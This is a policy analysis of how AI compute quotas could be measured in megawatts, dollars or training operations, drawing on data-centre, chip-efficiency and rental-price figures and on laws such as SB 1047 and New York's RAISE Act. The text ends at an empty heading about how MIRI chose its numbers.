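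In early December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious external fans. Inspectors with access to electricity meters would do better, provided they also meter on-site generators. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI companies short of grid connections have turned to their own gas turbines.

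Large data centres give some warning because they take time to build. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. Small clusters give almost no signal because they draw so little power. The 16 H100s that the treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored need roughly 27 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as 20 US homes use on average.

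### Which megawatts to cap

A power quota could limit the capacity that a site has contracted from the grid, its peak draw, or the energy it uses over a year. These differ a good deal in practice. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates that US data centres use only about half of their contracted capacity on average, because operators keep reserves for failures and maintenance. The industry is trying to raise that share. Under a quota on contracted capacity, an operator could therefore add a lot of computing, perhaps doubling it once, before reaching any physical limit.

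A cap on peak draw removes that slack but leaves the owner free to run the site all year. A cap on annual energy lets the operator trade running time for power. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, as does a 200-megawatt site running for six months. Both would perform the same number of operations, but the larger site would finish a training run in half the time. An annual energy cap therefore resembles a yearly FLOP budget that grows as chips become more efficient. A longer run gets no additional compute unless it extends into another year's allowance.

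An energy cap also affects training and inference differently. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80 percent of their computing capability when used for training and will reach only 20 percent for inference by 2030, because operators must keep spare capacity for peaks in demand. They put idle power at 20 percent of the rated maximum. If a busy server draws its full rated power, a training server then averages 84 percent of that maximum and an inference server 36 percent. The same annual energy allowance would therefore support more than twice as many servers for inference as for training. Few measurements exist of either utilization rate.

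### Losses between the grid and the chip

Epoch AI uses the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems to divide a data centre's power use at full load into nested layers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by that of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no losses to cooling, lighting or voltage conversion.

| Layer | Overhead factor | Megawatts left from 100 |
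|---|---|---|
| All computing equipment, after cooling and conversion losses | 1.4 | 71 |
| Servers, after network switches and management computers | 1.14 | 63 |
| AI chips, after processors, memory and links inside the servers | 1.53 | 41 |

The three factors multiply to 2.44, so about 41 percent of the site's power reaches the chips. An operator who lowers the first factor from 1.4 to 1.2, the value Epoch assumes for companies such as Google and Amazon, gets 17 percent more computing from the same grid connection. Perfect cooling and conversion would add 40 percent. Smith and colleagues think AI sites are already much better than 1.4. They model an annual average of 1.145 for 2024 and expect 1.136 in 2030. Epoch's factor is higher partly because it describes peak load, when hot weather makes cooling harder. If Smith and colleagues are right, better cooling would add little computing.

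Drafters can exclude these gains by capping the power of the computing equipment instead of the whole site. Capping only the chips' power would also exclude savings elsewhere in the servers, but inspectors would need to meter the chips separately or count them and look up their ratings, making the unit much less convenient.

### Growth in speed per watt

Better chips have improved the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers far more than better cooling has. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues divided the peak 16-bit speed of leading AI supercomputers by the peak power of the whole site, and found that this ratio grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5 percent a year. Where owners had not reported a site's power, the researchers estimated it from the number and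 type of chips, so the result depends partly on manufacturers' ratings.

For the chips alone, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly that rate in September 2026. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives a more recent estimate. It found that the energy Nvidia's data-centre chips need for a given number of 16-bit operations fell by about 31 percent a year, so speed per watt grew by a factor of 1.45 a year.

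For 16-bit operations, speed per watt grew 1.8-fold a year from 2016 to 2020 but only 1.3-fold a year from 2020 to 2024. A trillion operations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Part of the early gain came from adding dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, which the P100 lacked, and Nvidia can't repeat that gain. For 16-bit numbers, annual growth of 1.3-fold is probably a better guide to the next few years than 1.45-fold.

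Shorter number formats again raise the rate of improvement. *To Store or To Regenerate?* compares each chip at its lowest precision and reports that energy per operation falls by about 42 percent a year, so speed per watt grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This gain has the same limits as under a chip quota.

Speed per watt in 16-bit arithmetic has grown more slowly than speed per chip, which rose by a factor of 1.6 a year in leading supercomputers. This is because manufacturers have made chips faster partly by letting each one draw more power. Unlike a chip quota, a power quota counts that extra power.

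### Refitting a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a site may draw 100 megawatts at peak, and its owner replaces every chip with each new Nvidia generation. If the overhead factor stays at 2.44, the number of chips is:

chips = 100 megawatts ÷ (2.44 × rated power of one chip)

The table converts the result to H100-equivalents at 16 bits.

| Chip | Year | Rated power (watts) | Chips on site | H100-equivalents | Growth per year since previous row |
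|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 137,000 | 2,900 | |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 102,000 | 32,000 | 1.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 59,000 | 59,000 | 1.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 41,000 | 93,000 | 1.3 |

Computing speed rises 32-fold in eight years while the number of chips falls by 70 percent. The H100 row is realistic, if slightly low. Colossus, which used H100s and the similar H200s, had about 67,000 chips per 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, which would give 100,000 chips per 100 megawatts and leaves too little power for overhead.

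A different number format could change the last row. If the owner trained in the B200's 4-bit format instead of 8-bit, the shortest format the H100 supports, the site would do the work of about 187,000 H100s. The format matters even more for the next generation, Rubin. At 16 bits, a Rubin package would have to draw less than about 1,800 watts to beat the B200 in speed per watt. At 8 bits, where Rubin is almost four times as fast as the B200, it could draw up to 3,900 watts and still beat it.

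In Epoch's cost model, servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so refitting this site with new hardware would cost about $1.9 billion, roughly twice as much as the building and its power supply. Newer chips also come in denser racks that need liquid cooling, which an older building may lack.

Real sites show the same trend. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts two years later. Computing per megawatt would grow 2.7-fold, or about 1.65-fold a year. Epoch compares chips at 8 bits. The site starts with several older generations of Google's chips, so it has more to gain than a site that already has the latest hardware.

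### Demand for efficient chips

Without a cap on power, a buyer can choose a cheap but inefficient chip and pay for the extra electricity. Under a binding cap, the buyer will pay more for performance per watt and, as with a chip quota, retire old chips sooner. Scarce grid connections already have this effect. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total ownership cost, because data-centre builders struggle to secure enough power.

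A cap on power would therefore probably speed up the gains in chip efficiency that it has to keep pace with. Efficiency would also jump at the start, as buyers moved from the most popular chips to the most efficient ones. In 2024 Meta's in-house MTIA chip reached up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, 50 percent more than the H100's 1.4 trillion. Few buyers could have switched to it, though, because Meta built the chip for its own use. Equal quotas in megawatts would favour whichever country had access to the more efficient chips.

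### Training and serving users draw on the same power

A site's power capacity does not show what its owner uses it for. The same chips can train a new model at night and answer users' questions during the day. Epoch AI often can't establish which company uses a data centre, or what share of it, because developers rent capacity under confidential contracts. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates developers' total computing from the power capacity they disclose, but the estimates combine research, training and inference.

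How large a training run a power quota permits depends on how the firm splits its power between training and other uses. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35 percent of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and will take roughly 20 percent in 2030. A firm that used 20 percent of its power for training could increase its training computation about fivefold, without using more power, by devoting all of it to one training run. The quota would still limit the firm's total computing, but its past training runs would be a poor guide to the largest one it could carry out.

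Detailed meter readings might help distinguish training from inference, because training servers run near capacity for weeks while inference load follows users' daily habits. But this evidence is weak. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle AI servers may draw 50 percent of rated power, not 20 percent, which would make the difference smaller. An operator could also keep the load steady by running other work during quiet hours.

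### Singapore's megawatt allocations

Singapore already rations data-centre capacity in megawatts. The government stopped new construction in 2019 (Mallesons, *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*) and has since released capacity in competitive rounds. In a July 2023 pilot, it selected four operators for about 80 megawatts in total, according to *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) by the Economic Development Board (EDB), a government agency.

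The second round drew more than 20 proposals. On 21 August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia, as the board announced in *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). It will review the need for another round in 18 to 24 months.

EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) lists the conditions. Each site must have a PUE of 1.25 or better at full load, use computing equipment that meets a national efficiency standard, and take at least half its power from approved green sources. Singapore designed the scheme for energy and economic policy, and one of its aims is to attract more AI computing. The efficiency rules therefore work against the purpose of a compute quota, since they raise the amount of computing per megawatt. If computing per megawatt grows by a factor of 1.34 a year,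 a megawatt allocated in August 2026 supports about 2.5 times as much computing as one allocated in July 2023. That helps a government manage its electricity supply, but under a quota on AI capability, the allocation would have had to shrink by the same factor just to offset better hardware.

### Power thresholds in US moratoria

Several US proposals in 2026 would pause construction of large data centres, and the main ones define "large" in megawatts. The last column below shows how much computing capacity a site at the threshold could hold if its owner filled it with B200s, under the same assumptions as the 100-megawatt example.

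| Measure | Power threshold | Status | H100-equivalents at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | signed July 2026 | 47,000 |
| Maine, 18-month pause | over 20 megawatts | vetoed April 2026 | 19,000 |
| Federal moratorium bill | over 20 megawatts, with further tests | introduced March 2026 | 19,000 |

New York's order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts (Linklaters, *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*). Because the phrase covers capacity as well as actual use, an operator can't avoid the pause by promising to run a large site at half load. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying the effects on the grid, water, air and local communities. Governor Kathy Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner,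 *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a pause for similar reasons, but the governor vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt one redevelopment project (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

The federal *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, is closer to AI safety policy. It would halt construction until Congress requires federal approval of AI products before release, along with protections for workers, consumers and the environment. The halt would cover sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling on their hardware. It would also cover sites of any power used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. WRTV's *Sanders,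 Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

All three measures apply to individual sites and do not cap the total power of a state or firm. A developer could build several sites just below the threshold and link them by fibre-optic cable to train one model. The federal bill would close part of this gap by counting connected or adjacent sites under common control as one. It would also stop the "upgrading" of existing AI data centres, a term that appears to cover refitting them with faster chips. New York's order pauses permits, so an owner who can replace chips without a new permit could keep adding computing capacity during the pause.

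## Quotas counted in money

A cap on spending could prevent the owner of a site from refitting it every time a better chip appears, which a cap on power allows. A spending cap also works for every kind of hardware, and companies already record what they spend. But the amount of computing a dollar buys depends on the product, the supplier and the state of the market.

### Purchases, rent and the full cost of a run

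A spending cap could count what a firm pays for chips, what it pays to rent computing, or everything a training run costs, including staff and electricity. The same cap allows very different amounts of computing under each definition.

The number of operations a purchased chip performs depends on its speed and how long its owner runs it. An H100 bought for $26,000, a typical price in 2025, performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar if it runs for four years at half its 16-bit peak speed. Renting one for $2.35 an hour, the going rate on one-year contracts in March 2026, gives about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar at the same utilization. Renting costs more per operation partly because the price includes the server, the building and the electricity. A cap that counted only purchases would leave firms free to rent instead.

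An annual limit on purchases also lets a firm's stock of chips build up. Suppose a firm spends the same amount each year, retires no chips, and gets 1.49 times as much speed per dollar as the year before. In the fifth year it owns 13 times as much computing power as in the first, although speed per dollar has risen only fivefold. Drafters could avoid this by capping the total purchase price of all the chips a firm holds. Book value would be a poor substitute because it falls as chips age. Some cloud companies write chips off over six years, so a chip would use up less of the quota each year while working as fast as before.

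Adding electricity to the count changes little. With the overheads assumed in the 100-megawatt example, one H100 accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts at the meter. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour, or 6 percent of the March 2026 rent. Staff costs are harder to count, because researchers work on several models at once and the firm decides how to divide their salaries between projects. A cap on total cost also lets a firm move money from staff to computing. If computing started at 60 percent of the budget, the firm could spend up to two-thirds more on it without raising the total.

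### What a dollar of AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year between early 2023 and late 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, the researchers added up the Total Processing Performance (TPP) of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid:

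performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Each type is weighted by its share of spending, so a cheap and powerful chip that few people buy hardly affects the average. Nvidia's GB300, for example, has a weight of 53 percent in the last quarter of 2025 because it accounted for 53 percent of spending.

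The rate of 49 percent comes from fitting a smooth curve to twelve quarters of uneven growth. Performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, and it roughly doubled each year. The table gives averages calculated from Epoch's quarterly data.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
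|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | none |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | none |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20 percent |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60 percent |
| 2025, fourth | 2.32 | 79 percent |

Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when most buyers had already switched, the average rose by only 2 or 3 percent. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of 40 percent a year, well below the fitted rate. Three years of data with one change of generation can't firmly establish a long-run trend.

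However, two rough checks support a rate close to this. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, or growth by a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years. Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. If both trends cover comparable models, FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

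Speed per dollar improves at a rate near 1.5, between the rates for speed per chip and speed per watt, though the ranges overlap. Under a spending cap, the computing speed a firm could buy would rise in steps, mainly when it moved to a newer chip. A firm that kept buying H100s from early 2023 to late 2025 gained only about 8 percent a year in speed per dollar, from a modest price cut and general inflation. The same firm could get 2.3 times as much speed per dollar by moving to the GB300.

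Epoch's figures describe theoretical peak speed and cover only the chip or module, not the rest of the server. Except for the H100, the data use one price per chip for the whole period, so they exclude later discounts. The series ends in 2025, so the 49 percent that Epoch's dashboard still showed in November 2026 includes no 2026 prices.

### Why older estimates are lower

An older study by Epoch AI covered 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. It found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 33 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 36 percent. Growth was 40 percent a year for the 26 models that researchers commonly used in machine learning, and 26 percent for the models with the best speed per dollar in each month.

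The older study gave every model equal weight regardless of sales, and many of the models were not built for AI. The new one weights models by spending, so its average rises when buyers move to better chips, even if no new chips are released. The older study had already noted this effect. It suggested that machine-learning chips seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had become willing to pay for better ones, and it treated the slower rate for all models as the better measure of the hardware itself.

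The two studies also measured speed differently. The older one used 32-bit arithmetic, which matters little for training today, while the newer one used TPP, which reflects the speed of specialised circuits for shorter number formats. In the older data, the trend at 16 bits was about the same as at 32. An earlier estimate by AI Impacts, a research group, put the doubling time at 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic but only 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit operation, though Epoch thought its nine data points were too few to trust.

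The faster estimate better predicts what buyers under a quota will do, because a firm with a fixed budget will look for the best value on sale. But some of the growth since 2023 was a one-time gain from buyers switching to hardware that was already better value. A firm that already buys the best-value chips would see its quota erode more slowly than 49 percent a year, until a new generation of chips arrives.

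### Supplier margins and in-house chips

A dollar buys very different amounts of computing from different suppliers. These are Epoch's values for late 2025, on the same scale as before. The H20's value is for the third quarter, the last in which Epoch records sales of it.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0.32 | sale price |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | sale price |
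| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | procurement cost |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | procurement cost |

Epoch's price for an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Google's v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's best chip, the GB300, but that advantage would disappear if Google sold the v6e at 2.5 times what it pays, for a gross margin of 60 percent.

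A cap on actual spending would therefore favour companies that make their own chips. With the same budget, Google could acquire 2.5 times as much TPP as a rival that buys GB300s, and its spending on chip design might not count towards the cap. Other firms would have a reason to design their own chips too, or to merge with a supplier and get hardware at cost. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. Those sales should eventually establish a market price for TPUs, but Epoch's data does not yet include them.

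Equal caps in dollars can also allow two states very unequal amounts of computing. In 2025 a Chinese buyer of H20s got less than a third as much TPP per dollar as a buyer of H100s elsewhere, because export controls limited what Nvidia could sell in China. The H20's fast memory narrows the gap for inference.

The amount of computing a dollar buys also depends on the size of the order. In November 2026 SpaceX, which rents out part of its computing capacity, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The new price was roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying for large orders. Before the cut, small customers got about a fifth to a third less computing per dollar than those two companies.

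Regulators could remove these differences by valuing every chip at an official reference price, whatever its owner paid. They would then have to publish and update a price for each product, and the quota would work much like a limit on TPP, except that it would weight each chip by price instead of performance.

### Caps that rise with inflation

Legislators often index sums of money to consumer prices so that a limit keeps its real value. A spending cap on computing already loosens as hardware improves, and indexing loosens it faster. Epoch's figure of 49 percent annual growth in computing per dollar is adjusted for inflation, and in the same data the growth is 45 percent in ordinary dollars. From hardware alone, the computing allowed under a cap fixed in dollars grows by a factor of 1.45 a year, compared with 1.49 under a cap indexed to inflation.

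After five years, the fixed cap would allow 6.4 times as much hardware performance as at the start, and the indexed cap 7.3 times as much. Indexing adds to the increase, but far less than the improvement in chips does. Keeping the amount of computing constant would require adjusting the cap by an index of computing prices. If prices followed Epoch's trend, a $100 million cap in constant dollars would have to fall to $67 million after one year and $30 million after three, before any allowance for better algorithms.

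### Dearer computing in 2026

A fixed schedule of cuts would have worked badly in 2026, because the price of renting computing power rose. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the contracts they sign. Customers renewed some contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although analysts had expected old chips to get cheaper as Blackwell spread.

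One cause was demand, as AI agents that write software and tools that generate images and video needed far more inference than before. Supply also contributed, as memory prices rose to four to five times their level a year earlier, manufacturers raised server prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters. A cap on purchases would also have been affected, though less is known about chip prices. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the chip rental company Spheron, reports single H100s on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. The low end is close to the typical price a year earlier, even though the chip was by then almost four years old.

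Rents for newer chips rose much more. The table shows the B200's hourly rent at four points in 2026 and how much training computation $100 million would have bought at each, with the chip running at half its 16-bit peak speed.

| Date | B200 rent per hour | FLOP for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Late April | $4.95 | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 September | $6.75 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
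| 28 November | $9.52 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |

The spring prices come from the investor Tunguz and the September price from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Both quote an index by Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices. The last price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In less than nine months, a cap on rental spending would have tightened about fourfold without being revised. A regulator who had also lowered the cap to offset expected hardware progress would have tightened it further.

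Large developers' costs moved less than these short-term prices because they mostly hold contracts of four or five years. But longer-term data do not show falling rental prices for good hardware either. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks prices posted by 75 cloud providers. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, and only the oldest group of chips became cheaper. Some of the rise reflects better chips, because the mix of products changed over those two years.

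*英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), published by 华尔街见闻, reports from SemiAnalysis data that rental contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell by 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts. Much new capacity is due in 2027, and the new US export rule has also left about 300 megawatts of computing, previously rented to foreign customers, without tenants. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded that rents were falling only for clusters of under 5,000 chips without fast connections. He said rents were still rising for large, well-connected clusters, which are the kind a frontier training run needs.

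If a binding quota capped the largest developers' spending, they could no longer outbid each other for scarce chips, and chip prices would probably fall until the permitted spending bought most of what the factories produced. The quota would then restrict computing much less than its drafters had calculated from earlier prices.

### The $100 million test in California

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best-known attempt to write a sum of money into AI law. It set safety duties for models that met both of two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing. A quota would cap spending rather than trigger safety duties, but it would raise the same questions of measurement. The version the legislature passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also set thresholds for fine-tuned versions of such models, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

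Developers would have multiplied the computing they used by the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training began, as they reasonably assessed them, instead of using their actual bills. Companies that build their own chips would therefore have had no advantage. Staff costs would not have counted. Fines would have been based on the same computing cost, up to 10 percent of it for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

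The money test was a late addition. An earlier draft covered any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many in 2024, as Zvi recounts in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The performance test would still have covered a developer who used better algorithms to match the 2024 standard with fewer operations. Legislators replaced it with the $100 million condition, which exempts a model if computing becomes cheap enough that training it costs less than that.

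From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year. Inside Global Tech points out that the agency had no power over the dollar threshold, which would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index. The law would have applied only to models above both thresholds, so the one that took more compute to reach would have decided whether a model was covered. On Epoch's trend, the indexed dollar threshold would have exempted every run below about 7 × 10²⁶ operations after five years, even if the agency had left the computing threshold at 10²⁶.

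Actual prices since then would have made the test erratic. The table shows what 10²⁶ operations cost on H100s at half their 16-bit peak speed.

| Price used | Rent per hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $95 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $132 million |
| Recorded transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $154 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $198 million |
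| Amazon's on-demand price, 2026 | $6.88 | $386 million |

The same training run would have fallen outside the law in October 2025 and under it five months later. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the two middle prices for October 2026, which are for the same chip in the same week. Amazon's list price, recorded by IntuitionLabs, is higher than both. The bill did not specify which of these counted as the market price, and a developer near the threshold would naturally have chosen the lowest.

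Governor Gavin Newsom, in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), objected to thresholds based on cost and size, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive and largest models could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The message does not mention changing prices.

### New York's version

New York's legislators took up the same test a few months later in the RAISE Act. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It imposed duties on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. As in California, fines depended on computing cost, with a maximum of 5 percent of that cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones.

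The New York State Senate later amended the definition of cost to count only the final training run, leaving out experiments and failed attempts, and to use the average of published cloud prices in the United States. Published prices are easier to check than private contracts, but in 2026 they were much higher, so using them would have brought more models under the law. The amended bill added a $5 million test for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. It replaced the percentage fines with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and it had no adjustment for inflation.

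Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and a bill to rewrite it followed on 8 January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the computing-cost test but keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and later training towards it. The main duties now apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces that figure to the law California adopted after the veto. California legislators had raised it from $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

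Revenue is easy to audit and does not depend on the price of chips, but it would be of little use as the unit of a compute quota because it does not measure computing. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very large model while staying below a $500 million revenue threshold.

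## Quotas counted in total training computation

When New York's legislators removed the dollar test from their AI law, they kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which does not change with the price of computing. A ceiling on training FLOP has the same advantage over ceilings on chips, power or spending, because better hardware makes a run faster or cheaper without changing the largest run the ceiling permits. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes FLOP thresholds but accepts that the number of operations is the same on any hardware, so regulators don't have to count devices or reproduce a developer's setup.

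The difficulties with this unit are which operations to count and how much a developer can improve a model with few or no counted operations.

### Estimating a run before it starts

Language models process text as tokens, which are short fragments averaging a little less than a word. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

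When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a ceiling of 10²⁴. A model twice as large would stay under the ceiling only with about half as much text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify using training computation partly on the grounds that one threshold covers both the size of the model and the amount of data.

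Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula must use the number of parameters active per token, which can be far below the total. Hooker notes that the 2024 policies did not specify whether to count the training of all experts or only of those active in use, and recommends counting the training of every expert.

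Inspectors can check the estimate against the hardware. Nvidia says the reinforcement learning stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, in which the model practised on problems and received feedback, took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 30 percent utilization, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But Nvidia used 8-bit numbers to generate the practice answers and 16-bit numbers to update the parameters. Using the H100's 8-bit speed would double the estimate.

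### Which operations count

A FLOP ceiling is independent of hardware only if operations in short number formats count in full. If the rule weighted each operation by its length in bits, as TPP does for chips, a developer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could perform four times as many operations under the same ceiling. The treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by using the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one full operation. Heim and co-author Leonie Koessler also advise lawmakers to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", in case developers start training with other kinds of arithmetic.

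Decisions about which stages of development to count matter more. The table applies different rules to the 10-billion-parameter model above, assuming that reinforcement learning adds 20 percent to the computation and that a dense "teacher" model wrote a fifth of the training text. The teacher has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses about two operations per parameter to write a token, because its parameters don't change.

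| Included in the count | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the synthetic text | 6 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The total varies twelvefold. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would allow this model if only pre-training counted and forbid it under every broader rule.

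In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training alone, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version of a model would be impractical. They also noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. This last argument is weaker now, because Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 20 percent as much computation on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pre-training the base model.

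A year later, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Heim and three other researchers recommended a broader rule. It would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. The EU's guidelines take a similar approach, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

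The computation used to produce synthetic data is hard to count because developers discard much of what they generate and may reuse the rest in several models. The treaty by Scher and colleagues covers only processes that optimise a model's parameters, so it apparently leaves out the computation used to generate text beforehand with a finished model.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, which raises the question of whether the teacher's training computation should count toward the student's total. The EU guidelines include it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). When a threshold triggers duties, this rule brings small but capable models into scope. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, it would outlaw every student of a teacher above that level, however little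 the student had learned from it, so a treaty would need to set a minimum amount of teaching below which the rule did not apply.

Developers also train many experimental models that they never release. Epoch AI says this research could use far more computation than the final run for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. It adds that even relatively open developers have not disclosed how much computation their research uses. The Joint Research Centre study's rule would leave out experiments whose parameters do not end up in the deployed model. Under the treaty, large searches for the best training settings count if they update parameters.

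Counting all training computation can also discourage safety training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that accounting rules should not discourage responsible risk management. If safety training counts towards a hard ceiling, a developer near the limit has to give up some capability to do more safety training.

### How MIRI chose its numbers

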